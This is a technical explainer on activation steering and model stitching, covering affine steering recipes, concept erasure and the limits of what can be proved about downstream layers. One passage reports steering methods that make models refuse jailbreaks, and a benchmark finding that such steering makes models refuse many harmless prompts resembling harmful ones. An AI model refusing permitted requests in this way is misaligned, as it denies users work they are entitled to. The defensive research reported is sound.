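# Model stitching and steering matrices: when an inserted affine map leaves the rest of a network working as intended

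## Stitching layers and steering maps are the same operation

Activation steering changes a trained neural network's behavior by editing its intermediate results as it runs, leaving its weights unchanged. It is mostly used on language models, for instance to reduce toxic text or gender bias. Model stitching compares two trained networks by joining the first layers of one to the last layers of the other through a small connecting layer and measuring how well the hybrid performs. It comes from computer vision, where researchers used it to study whether separately trained networks represent images in the same way. Both methods usually insert an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) before layers whose weights are already fixed. Stitching experiments therefore bear on a question about steering that is hard to test directly, namely whether the later layers still compute as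 they did before, apart from the intended change.

### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) and returns another, and training sets the weights that determine which function each layer computes. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a network with m layers as f = f_m ∘ … ∘ f_1, where ∘ means "applied after", so the input goes through f_1 first. The output vector of an intermediate layer is called a hidden state, also known as an activation or representation.

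Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither of them replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that at any one position, in the form that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives,

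h after the block = h before the block + attention update + MLP update.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to, with hundreds of coordinates in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The stream does no processing itself, and the layers have no other channel between them. If we cut a transformer between two blocks, everything the later blocks receive about the input comes through the vectors at the cut.

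They also observe that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, and that the stream has no preferred axes. If you rotate the stream and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly the same. A single coordinate therefore has no meaning apart from the matrices that use it. There is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to use the same coordinates, so joining them requires a map.

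### One formula for both

Cut a network A after some layer and write it as A = A_late ∘ A_early. Cut a second network B in the same way. An affine map is a function T(h) = Wh + b, with a matrix W and a constant vector b. The stitched network is

B_late ∘ T ∘ A_early.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, define stitching as passing an input through the early layers of network A (the sender), then a stitching layer T, then the late layers of network B (the receiver). They apply the same matrix W and bias b to every token's vector in a transformer, and to every position in the image in an image network. T has to be flexible enough to align the two networks' coordinates, but weak enough that a good score reflects the two half-networks rather than T itself.

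Now let B be the same network as A, cut in the same place:

A_late ∘ T ∘ A_early.

Balogh and Jelasity call this self-stitching and remark that it simply inserts a transformation after the given layer. The same formula describes a steered network. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) define affine steering as Wh + b applied to a language model's hidden states. The weights stay fixed and the remaining layers process the modified state, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes.

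A steering map is an affine map inserted to change a network's behaviour. Its insertion site is the layer and token positions where it acts, and the downstream computation is everything the network computes after that. The site can include one token position or many. For example, *VIAS* (2026) repeats its edit at every step as the model generates text.

The common steering methods differ in their choice of W and b. *Angular Steering* (2025) gives formulas for the two most popular, adding a direction (h + αd) and projecting one out (h − ddᵀh), where d is a vector of length one and α sets the strength. With I for the identity matrix, and d = (1, 0) in a toy state of two coordinates:

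| Operation | W | b | The state (3, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | I | 0 | (3, 1) |
| Add d with strength 2 | I | 2d | (5, 1) |
| Project out d | I − ddᵀ | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Swap the two coordinates | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 3) |

The second row is a steering vector, and the last is one example of a general steering matrix. Adding a vector shifts every state by the same amount, which preserves the difference between any two states. Projection makes two states identical if they differed only along d, and no later layer can recover the difference at that position. A general matrix can also stretch, rotate and mix coordinates.

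There are intermediate cases. Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, write linear steering as adding W₁W₂ᵀh + b to the state h, so the full matrix is I + W₁W₂ᵀ. If W₁ and W₂ have only a few columns, the W₁W₂ᵀh term can move the state in only a few directions. The erasure method that Singh and colleagues build on combines a projection W with the offset b = μ − Wμ, where μ is the average hidden state. Then T(μ) = μ, so removing the concept leaves the average state unchanged.

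Steering is the same operation as self-stitching, with two qualifications. First, some steering is conditional. The steering functions of Singh and colleagues act only on text that has the unwanted property, so the network contains a switch as well as an affine map. Second, the insertion site matters. Adila and Cooper distinguish steering a block's whole output from steering the MLP's output before the block adds it to the stream. The second kind of edit cannot reach the part of the state that bypasses the MLP. They measured that it covers at most about 70% of what fine-tuning (further training of the weights) changes in a block's output, and about 40% in some layers. It is generally not an affine function of the whole stream, so it isn't self-stitching in the sense above. The exception is adding a constant vector, which has the same effect at any point in the sum.

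### Where stitching came from

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the stitching layer. The paper also uses self-stitching for repair, inserting a trained affine map into a single network to undo the effect of turning images upside down. The network, an image classifier, gave the wrong top label on 43% of upright images and 75% of upside-down ones. A map after the first convolutional layer brought the error on upside-down images back to 43%, and a map after the fifth brought it down to 51%.

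Lenc and Vedaldi replaced the classifier's early layers with those of other networks. With no map in between, the error was above 99%, even when the other network had been trained on the same images. A trained stitching layer cut it to 43% at the first convolutional layer, 46% at the fourth and 50% at the fifth. When the early layers came from a network trained to recognise places, the error at the fifth layer was 65%. They concluded that early layers hold generic image codes and later ones are more specific to the task.

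Two groups independently took up the method in 2021. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined pairs of convolutional networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. A single affine layer often brought the hybrid close to the receiver's accuracy, and their worst case reached 80% of it.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines the stitching penalty as the error of the hybrid with the best available stitch minus the error of the receiver. Joining networks trained identically from different starting points gave a penalty of at most about 3% at every layer. Joining networks trained with labels to networks that had learned their features without labels gave at most about 5%. An untrained sender gave a high penalty, particularly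 at later layers, so the stitch was evidently not learning the whole task. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on only 10,000. Bansal and colleagues took these results as support for the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks arrive at roughly the same representations.

That reading is no longer accepted. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) reported that layers far apart in depth could also be stitched with high accuracy, and later experiments qualified the conclusion much further. The measurements are still valid. An affine map is very often enough to get correct answers from a receiver's late layers, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to steer a network, but it is far from proof that those layers are working normally.

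### What it can mean to preserve a computation

A stitch succeeds if the hybrid does what the receiver did. This is trivial in self-stitching, because the identity map achieves it perfectly. The identity map fails at steering, because a steering map has to change one behaviour and preserve the rest. A change in any other behaviour is an off-target effect.

Experimenters can check a stitch on any input against the receiver's own hidden state, which is what the stitch should have produced. A steering map has such a reference only where the behaviour should stay the same. Where the behaviour should change, the network has no ordinary hidden state on that input that matches the desired answer, so experimenters have to find a stand-in. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), they steer the model on a shuffled prompt and use hidden vectors from the matching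 correct prompt for comparison.

In one sense an inserted map always preserves the downstream computation. The late weights do not change, so A_late is the same function as before. What changes is the set of vectors that reach it. Training shaped A_late only on the states that A_early produces, and a map can send it an off-distribution state, one unlike those the network produces on ordinary inputs. So "preserved" has to mean something more specific, and there are at least four candidates:

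- Same outputs. The final answers match over some stated set of inputs. Fitting a map for this is task-loss matching.
- Same hidden state at the site. The vector that leaves T is close to the one the receiver would normally have there. Fitting a map for this is direct matching.
- Same hidden states in later layers. The states match at each layer between the site and the output.
- Same mechanism. The output depends on the same information, and the same components process it in the same way.

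*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) has a training objective for each of the first three. It also distinguishes two versions of "same outputs". One can train a stitch to give the correct labels or to reproduce the receiver's full output probabilities, including its mistakes. The paper finds that stitches trained in these two ways can behave differently.

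If the state at the site is exactly the same, everything downstream is too, because the late half computes its result from that state alone. But the same result downstream doesn't require the same state. Lenc and Vedaldi found that, from the third convolutional layer on, maps trained on the classification task gave a much lower classification error than maps trained to reproduce the features, although the latter reproduced them more closely. Csiszárik and colleagues produced a stronger example. They stitched a trained network to itself, started from the identity map, and trained the matrix to keep accuracy up while lowering CKA, an index of similarity between two sets of hidden states that equals 1 for a perfect match. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy barely changed. Their stitches between separately trained networks of the same family had an average CKA of about 0.92, so by this index the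 matrix made the network's states less similar to the originals than stitched states from a different network are on average.

Requiring the same hidden state at the site is of almost no use as a standard for steering, because a steering vector moves every state by b, including the states on inputs it was meant to leave alone. A steering matrix can leave some states fixed, but if those states spread out in every direction, the only affine map that fixes them all is the identity. Requiring the same hidden states in later layers is hardly better in a transformer. Each block adds its update to the residual stream, so after any number of further blocks the steered state differs from the original by b plus the total change in the later updates. The difference vanishes only if those changes cancel b. Saying that a steering vector leaves other behaviours alone must therefore mean that later layers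 don't respond to the shift in ways that affect those behaviours. The extreme case is a shift in the behavioural null space, the set of changes to a hidden state that leave the network's final output the same over a stated set of inputs.

A toy example of a network's late half shows why the stated set of inputs matters, and how the mechanism can change when the output does not. The late half receives two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and computes their sum. It also has a unit that equals h₁ − 10 when h₁ is above 10, and zero otherwise. The score is the sum plus this unit, and the answer is yes if the score is positive. On ordinary inputs both numbers lie between −5 and 5, so the unit is always zero. Adding (1, −1) to the state changes neither the sum nor the unit on any ordinary input, so that shift is in the behavioural null space.

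Suppose an input gives the state (−4, −1), so the score is −5 and the answer is no, but we want a yes. Adding (6, 0) gives (2, −1), which has a score of 1 and is well within the ordinary range. Adding (20, −20) gives (16, −21). The coordinates still sum to −5, but the silent unit now contributes 6, so the score is again 1. The silent unit is a hidden pathway, meaning a later computation that is inactive on ordinary inputs but can be switched on by an intervention. The second edit is a wrong-mechanism success because it gives the expected answer through a hidden pathway. Its output is identical to the first edit's, and a smaller step in the same direction had no effect.

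## How steering matrices are computed and what each recipe guarantees

Most recipes for a steering map use a formula to compute W and b from hidden states at the insertion site, collected on two sets of texts, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. They don't use the network's output. A smaller group trains W and b by gradient descent on the network's final output. The formulas come with theorems about the vectors the map produces, but those theorems don't cover the later layers.

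### Moving one class of states onto another

We call the two sets of states the source class and the target class, with means μ₁ and μ₂. The most common recipe, difference of means, adds the vector v = μ₂ − μ₁. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) computes it from the states at the last token of the user's turn, using prompts that elicit a behaviour and prompts that don't.

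Singh and colleagues proved that, among affine maps that act only on source states and give them the target's mean, adding v has the smallest mean squared change. This is because the mean squared change equals the squared length of the average change plus the variance of the change. Matching the means fixes the average change at v, so the mean squared change is smallest when the variance is zero, which means every source state moves by exactly v.

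*LEACE* (2023) proves that two classes have equal means exactly when no linear classifier can tell them apart, meaning that none has a lower expected loss than giving the same answer every time. Steering gives this guarantee only if the map acts on source states alone, because adding v to every state moves both classes together and leaves the gap between their means unchanged. Singh and colleagues therefore need a rule for deciding which states to steer. For gender they trained a small classifier, which was 96.8% accurate, and for toxicity they steered the states that were closer to the source mean than to the target mean. The guarantee also covers only the full vector v, whereas most people multiply v by a strength they have tuned by experiment. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the means are equal. If one class scores −1,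 −1 and 2 and the other always scores 0, both average 0, but the second class still scores higher in two comparisons out of three.

A bigger problem in practice is that v contains every average difference between the two sets of texts, wanted or not. To test this, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, introduced a confound by taking about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. They steered with the target's mean minus the average of all class means. The score on AxBench, a steering benchmark marked from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the steering vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction. They then projected the vector onto directions in which the target class varies more than the other classes do, which raised the score to 0.543 on the same skewed data. The projected vector no longer moves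 one mean onto the other, so the optimality theorem doesn't apply to it, even though it steered better.

Matching the means leaves the shape of the source class as it was. Singh and colleagues also derived the map that matches the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the states vary in each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together:

T(h) = W(h − μ₁) + μ₂, with W = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2).

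This map has the smallest mean squared change of any affine map that gives the source states the target's mean and covariance. If both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), it is also the optimal transport map between them, meaning that no map of any kind turns one into the other with a smaller mean squared change. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the covariances are equal, W becomes the identity and the map just adds a steering vector. If the classes aren't Gaussian, the map still matches the mean and covariance, but nothing else.

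The extra matching helped in the experiments of Singh and colleagues. In one, they predicted people's professions from short biographies, using hidden states from Llama2-7b. The gap in true positive rate between men and women was 0.143 without steering, 0.139 with matched means and 0.085 with matched covariances too, while accuracy stayed near 79%. In GPT-2 large, the share of toxic completions fell from 25% to 16% with matched means and 9% with matched covariances too. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts the text, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7 respectively. But in both tests, very little computation follows the steering, so there is little for it to disturb. In the first, they trained a new linear classifier on the steered states, and in the second, they steered the last hidden state, just before the model picks a token.

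### Erasing a concept

Erasure removes the information that separates two classes instead of moving one class onto the other. The method in *LEACE*, which has the same name as the paper, uses the mean μ and covariance Σ of all the states together:

T(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ).

Read from right to left, the formula first centres the state and whitens it, which means rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P then keeps only the component along the single whitened direction in which the class means differ. The map converts that component back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from the state. Of all affine maps that prevent every linear classifier from detecting the concept, this one makes the smallest mean squared change to the states, whichever inner product we use to measure length. The same map applies to every state, so we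 don't need to know a state's class when the model runs.

Erasure may be the wrong goal for toxicity. Singh and colleagues note that a model that can't distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might produce toxic text more often.

The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, and later layers are not linear. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes a variant that uses each state's true label, and warns that it can increase what a nonlinear model recovers about the concept even though the linear information is gone. Singh and colleagues' steering functions also treat states differently by class, so the same concern applies to them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes another variant, SPLINCE, which keeps the covariance between the states and a chosen task label. This protects one other behaviour, but only the linear information about it at the site.

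### A two-dimensional example

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. The source class has mean (0, 2), and its coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. The target class has mean (4, 2), and its coordinates have variance 2.5 and covariance 1.5. The steering vector is v = (4, 0). Because the source covariance Σ₁ is the identity, the matrix W is the square root of the target covariance Σ₂, with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). If the classes are equally common, erasure leaves the second coordinate unchanged and replaces the first with its best linear guess from the second, which is 2 + (3/7)(h₂ − 2).

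| State | Add v | Match mean and covariance | Erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source mean (0, 2) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Source state (1, 2) | (5, 2) | (5.5, 2.5) | (2, 2) |
| Target mean (4, 2) | (8, 2) | (10, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Neither class (0, −5) | (4, −5) | (0.5, −8.5) | (−1, −5) |

The vector and the matrix have nearly the same effect on the source class, with mean squared changes of 16 and 17. The extra 1 comes from reproducing the correlation, which the vector doesn't do. A nonlinear reader that multiplies the two coordinates' deviations from (4, 2) could distinguish real target states from vector-steered ones, because the product would average 1.5 on the former and 0 on the latter.

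The third row shows what happens when no rule exempts the target class. Both steering maps then overshoot, whereas erasure moves the two means to the same point by design.

The last state is 7 standard deviations from the source mean and more than 4 from the target mean, so it belongs to neither class. The nearest-mean rule would steer it anyway, because it is closer to the source mean (distance 7) than to the target mean (about 8.1). The vector moves it 4 to the right, as it does every state. The matrix moves it mostly downwards, by (0.5, −3.5), away from both classes. W was fitted to the spread of states around (0, 2), so it extrapolates far from there, and its error can grow in proportion to the distance.

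Whether either move is harmful depends on the late layers. If they use only the first coordinate and output yes when it is above 3, the vector would change their output and the matrix would not. If they use only the second coordinate, the vector would have no effect, but the matrix might well change the output. The calculation of v and W doesn't use the late layers, so each recipe would give both networks the same map.

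### Newer maps built from class statistics

Several recent methods replace the full covariance map with something easier to compute or more flexible. AcT and LinEAS, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes them, fit a separate one-dimensional affine transport map for each coordinate, so W is diagonal. In the example above, such a W would stretch both coordinates by about 1.58 and leave them uncorrelated. The result also depends on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in the residual stream.

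Abdullaev and colleagues found that the states for a single concept often form clusters. They therefore divide each class into clusters, match the clusters by optimal transport, and move each state by a weighted average of the shifts between clusters, with nearby clusters counting most. The shift depends nonlinearly on the state, so the map isn't affine. The guarantee is also weaker, since averaging several possible destinations gives the best single guess in squared error but doesn't ensure that the steered states have the target's distribution.

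Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, start from a probe, a small classifier that scores how strongly a state expresses a concept. If the score is quadratic in h, with matrix A and linear coefficients a, then stepping uphill on it with strength α gives

T(h) = (I + 2αA)h + αa.

They also prove that, among smooth scores, only those that are at most quadratic give an affine map. With Gaussian classes, the uphill direction is Σ₂⁻¹(μ₂ − h) − Σ₁⁻¹(μ₁ − h), a pull towards the target and a push away from the source. If the covariances are equal, this is a constant vector, and if both are the identity, it is the difference of means. A small enough step in this direction raises the probe score, but it doesn't necessarily make the state look more like the target. At (0, −5) in the example, the direction is about (−0.1, −4.1). Moving that way makes the state less likely under both classes, but the probe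 becomes more confident because the log-likelihood falls faster under the narrow source class.

### Ridge regression on paired states

Class statistics are all one has when there is no natural partner for each state. Sometimes there is one, for instance when the same sentence exists in two languages. Put the centred source states in the columns of X and their centred partners in the columns of Y. Ridge regression then minimises ‖WX − Y‖² + λ‖W‖², which has the solution

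W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹, b = μ₂ − Wμ₁.

W is guaranteed to have the lowest penalised squared error on the training pairs. λ is commonly set to a small fraction of the average variance. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) uses 1% after compressing the states, for example to 50 coordinates, so that W has 2,500 entries.

The choice of λ affects what the map does to unusual states. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which uses ridge maps to carry steering vectors between models, notes that a small λ lets the map amplify directions in which the source states hardly vary, and that a large λ suppresses this amplification. Both can cause problems for steering, because a small λ can turn small deviations into large ones, while a large λ shrinks W towards zero in those directions and so loses information that was rare in the training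 pairs. If the aim is to leave unfamiliar directions unchanged, it is better to write W = I + Δ and penalise Δ instead of W.

As a further safeguard, *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses ridge regression to fit a matrix Δ to states h that have first gone through a fixed projection P. If the edit adds ΔPh to the state, then every state with Ph = 0 is unchanged. This protects ordinary inputs to the extent that their states lie in the directions P removes.

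Even a good ridge fit produces states that cluster more tightly around their mean than real target states do, because the best guess of a vector varies less than the vector itself. The later layers can therefore receive states that are too close to the mean, even when the map has the lowest possible error on the pairs.

### Training on the output

*ReFT* (2024) introduced the best-known recipe that uses the output. Its main version, LoReFT, is

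T(h) = h + Rᵀ(Ah + a − Rh).

R has r perpendicular rows of length one, where r is far smaller than the number of coordinates in the hidden state h. LoReFT replaces the state's components along those r directions with Ah + a, a learned affine function of the whole state. Written as Wh + b, the map has W = I − RᵀR + RᵀA and b = Rᵀa. A simpler version, DiReFT, adds B₂ᵀ(B₁h + a) to the state and doesn't require perpendicular, unit-length rows. LoReFT's formula comes from an interpretability experiment in which researchers overwrite part of one input's hidden state with the corresponding part from another input, but LoReFT learns the replacement values instead of copying them.

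Training adjusts R, A and a to make the desired text more likely, while the model's weights stay frozen. The edit applies at chosen layers, to a fixed number of positions at the start and end of the prompt. The edit needs few parameters. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), rank 4 is often enough, and LoReFT at that rank is still a competitive baseline on AxBench.

LoReFT guarantees only that, at the site, every component of the state outside the r directions stays exactly the same. Within those directions, the new values can be anything that lowers the loss, including values the network never produces on its own. A low loss may therefore come from a hidden pathway, as later experiments show.

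Strict direct matching needs a reference for each state. Only ridge regression has these references, so the class-based recipes match whole populations instead.

| Recipe | Guarantee on the data used for fitting | Kind of matching |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Smallest mean squared change that makes the class means equal | Direct, by class |
| Mean and covariance | The same, with equal covariances as well | Direct, by class |
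| LEACE | Smallest mean squared change that defeats every linear classifier | Neither: it has no target state |
| Ridge regression | Lowest penalised squared error to each state's partner | Direct, state by state |
| LoReFT | No change outside r directions | Task-loss |

"Smallest change" here means the smallest squared distance at the site, averaged over the fitting data. The phrase can mislead because later layers can amplify one direction far more than another, so a small change at the site may have a large effect on the output. To erase a concept throughout a model, *LEACE* fits the erasers one layer at a time, in order, because each edit changes the states that reach the next layer.

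### When a steering map is a weight edit

A steering map is sometimes exactly the same function as a change to the weights. Suppose it comes straight after a linear layer that computes Vx + c. Then

W(Vx + c) + b = (WV)x + (Wc + b),

so one can store WV and Wc + b as the layer's new weights and throw the map away. If the map comes just before the layer, the new weights are VW and Vb + c. Zhu and Khalili use these identities to build steering into a model at no running cost. The map has to act at every token position and on every input, because weights do. A map with an if-clause, or one that acts only on the last few tokens of a prompt, has no such equivalent.

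Edits to the residual stream are harder to fold into the weights because the stream is a running sum with no weights of its own, as *ReFT* notes. Glass and colleagues fold in a projection at all layers exactly, by applying it to every matrix that writes to the stream. This works because projecting each term of a sum gives the same result as projecting the sum. A constant offset can't go into the weight matrices, as they note, but it can go into a bias. Adding a steering vector after a block at every position is the same as adding it to the bias of the last layer of that block's MLP.

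A general matrix W at a single point in the stream usually has no such equivalent. Editing the matrices that write to the stream before that point would also change what the earlier blocks read. Editing the matrices that read from the stream after that point would also apply W to the updates that later blocks add, which the steering map doesn't change. Normalisation adds another problem because each block rescales the state before reading it, and applying W before the rescaling generally gives a different result from applying it after.

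A looser equivalence holds for small weight changes. In the MLP of most current language models, two matrices, G and U, read the state h, and a third, D, writes the result m back as Dm. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that, ignoring squared and higher terms, changing G and U has the same effect as shifting the state by Δh before the MLP, provided GΔh = (ΔG)h and UΔh = (ΔU)h. Changing D adds the term (ΔD)m, which an edit after the MLP can reproduce but a shift before it generally can't. The paper notes that this analysis is local and may break down for large changes.

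Some differences between fine-tuning and steering remain however small the weight change is. A one-dimensional version of an example from the same paper is a block that computes x + ReLU(x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Inputs −2, −1 and 1 give −2, −1 and 2. Fine-tuning can change the ReLU term separately, and tripling it gives −2, −1 and 4. A steering map applied after the block acts only on the sum, so it cannot make the same change. The only affine map that leaves −2 and −1 unchanged is the identity, which also leaves 2 unchanged.

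Converting a weight edit into a steering vector loses information for a similar reason. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, compute how the hidden state moves as one gradually turns on a fine-tuned weight update. The movement depends on the input, so they average it over a dataset, which gives the best single vector in squared error. Their error bound grows with the spread of the hidden states and with how fast the movement changes from one state to another. The same problem arises for prompts in *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025). Vector and matrix updates can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly, but each token needs its own update, so using one update for all tokens requires some form of averaging.

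Adila and colleagues trained low-rank linear maps after every block, on the output loss, and came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning's accuracy on average, with 0.04% of the parameters. Adding the exact shift that fine-tuning causes in each hidden state reproduces the fine-tuned model perfectly. But when Adila and Cooper replaced that shift with its best linear approximation in an earlier blog post, the output probabilities were no closer to the fine-tuned model's than ReFT's were, and often further away. So the maps that do well on benchmarks probably don't do so by reproducing the fine-tuned model's hidden states.

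## What can be proved about the layers after the insertion

The formulas for W and b don't use the later layers, so a guarantee about those layers needs a separate proof. For a single later matrix, the proof is one line of algebra. For all the later layers together, the available estimates tend to be reliable only for small edits, and the bounds tend to be too loose to use.

### A single later matrix

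Suppose a later layer reads the hidden state h through a weight matrix A. After the steering map, the layer receives

A(Wh + b) = Ah + A[(W − I)h + b].

A(Wh + b) equals Ah exactly when the change in the state, (W − I)h + b, lies in the null space of A, the set of vectors that A sends to zero. For a steering vector, W = I, so the condition is Ab = 0, which holds for every state or for none. For a steering matrix, the change depends on h, so we have to check the condition for every h we care about. If the differences between those states span the whole space, the condition becomes A(W − I) = 0 and Ab = 0.

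For example, let A add the two coordinates of the state, and let T(h) = (h₁ + 2h₂, −h₂). The state (1, 3) becomes (7, −3), which is a large change, but both sum to 4. T preserves the sum of the coordinates for every state, so inserting it never changes A's output.

Making the change zero on the states that should stay the same also satisfies the condition. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this to make a model refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. It adds λΔh to the state h, where λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix, and requires Δh = 0 for a sample of harmless prompts. It then fits Δ by regularised least squares so that Δh is close to a fixed refusal vector on harmful prompts. If Δh = 0 for each sampled state, Δh is also zero for every weighted sum of those states. Wherever the edit is exactly zero, the later layers cannot behave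 differently, whatever they compute. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* relies on the same fact.

In practice the edit is only close to zero on harmless states. A large sample of these states usually varies at least slightly in every direction, which leaves zero as the only Δ that satisfies the condition. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the directions with the least variation as if they had none. They also typically take the sample from the last token of each prompt, so the constraint doesn't directly cover other positions.

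The method still did well on their tests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average defence rate against seven kinds of jailbreak rose from 48% to 92%, and the average score on four tests of usefulness was 67.3, against 67.1 without steering. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt stopped all the jailbreaks but cut the usefulness score to 29.1. The method is less reliable on harmless prompts unlike those in the sample. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaSteer and three other methods, and found that steering can make a model refuse many harmless prompts that resemble a harmful one, even when its score on a general knowledge test hardly changes.

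### The behavioural null space

To cover all the later layers at once, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, replace the matrix A with an arbitrary function ψ. For a set X of hidden states, they define the behavioural null space as

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

If ψ is the whole downstream computation, adding a vector from this set to any state in X leaves the output unchanged. The set is defined like the null space of a matrix, but it is generally not a linear subspace. A vector can belong to it when twice that vector does not, because the larger shift may activate a downstream unit that the smaller one leaves inactive. So finding that a vector has no effect at one steering strength doesn't prove that it has none at a higher one.

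A steering matrix applies a shift that depends on the state, so the requirement becomes ψ(Wh + b) = ψ(h) for every h in X. This is weaker than requiring every shift to lie in N(ψ, X), because each shift has to leave the output of ψ unchanged only at the state it is applied to.

Grant and colleagues point out that a shift in the behavioural null space can still change the activations in later layers, provided the changes cancel before the output. Such a shift doesn't undermine claims about what the network outputs, but it may undermine claims about how a particular layer works. Grant and colleagues also define dormant changes, which are shifts that have no effect in some contexts but do in others. A perfectly targeted steering vector would fit that definition, because it would affect only the intended inputs. An unwanted side effect that nobody has triggered yet would fit it too, so the definition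 can't be used to tell the two apart.

### Why exact invisibility is rare in a transformer

A shift in the residual stream leaves the later layers unaffected only if it has no effect on any attention head or MLP in any later block. Many shifts have no effect on a single head. In Llama 3 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and a head multiplies them by three matrices with 128 rows each, so at least 4,096 − 384 = 3,712 dimensions of shifts have no effect on it. But the MLP in the same block multiplies the stream by matrices with more rows than columns, and the null space of such a matrix normally contains only the zero vector.

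Even that would not be enough, because the skip connections carry the stream past each layer and would take the shift to the end of the network unchanged. The output matrix there has one row for each token in the vocabulary, usually far more rows than the stream has coordinates. The shift disappears from the output only if this last step is unaffected by it or if later updates happen to cancel it.

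*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument. It shows that a transformer is a real-analytic function if its MLPs use smooth activations such as GELU. A real-analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, and it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For a fixed hidden state, the squared change in the output is also a real-analytic function of the shift v. If any shift changes the output there, the shifts that leave it exactly the same form a set with no volume, so a randomly chosen shift has probability zero of being one of them. Exceptions are still possible, because a set with no volume can contain a whole line or plane.

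One such exception comes from normalisation. Most transformers rescale the state before each layer reads it and again before the output. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe LayerNorm, the older method, as three steps. It removes the component of the state along (1, 1, …, 1), scales what is left to length one, and multiplies by the square root of the number of coordinates. Learned scales and offsets then follow. RMSNorm skips the first step. So if we add the same number to every coordinate, LayerNorm removes the shift and RMSNorm does not:

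| State | After LayerNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (1.34, 0.45) |
| (5, 3), the same state with 2 added to each coordinate | (1, −1) | (1.21, 0.73) |

In a model with LayerNorm before every layer and before the output, each layer therefore receives the same input as it would without the shift, and adds the same update. The skip connections carry the shift forward until the final LayerNorm removes it. The shift can be any size and can even depend on the state h, so a steering matrix can include a term that adds cᵀh to every coordinate without changing the model's output. This applies to GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, but not to Llama 2 and Llama 3, which use RMSNorm.

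A shift that never changes anything can't steer the network towards the desired behaviour. But because such shifts exist, two steering vectors can differ in length and direction and still have exactly the same effect.

RMSNorm has a narrower exception. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its output does not depend on the length of the state, so doubling the state just before the final RMSNorm has no effect. Doubling it earlier does, because the next layer computes the same update but adds it to a stream twice as large, which makes the update half as large relative to the stream.

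### First-order estimates

Since exact conditions are so hard to meet, the natural next step is to estimate how much the output changes. If the map changes the state by δ = (W − I)h + b, then

ψ(h + δ) = ψ(h) + J(h)δ + remainder.

The Jacobian J(h) is the matrix of partial derivatives of ψ at h. If ψ is smooth, the remainder shrinks with the square of the length of δ, so halving a small edit cuts the remainder to about a quarter. To look for off-target effects, one can multiply only the rows of J(h) for outputs that should stay the same by δ and check whether the result is close to zero. This check accounts for every later layer, but only for how those layers behave very close to h.

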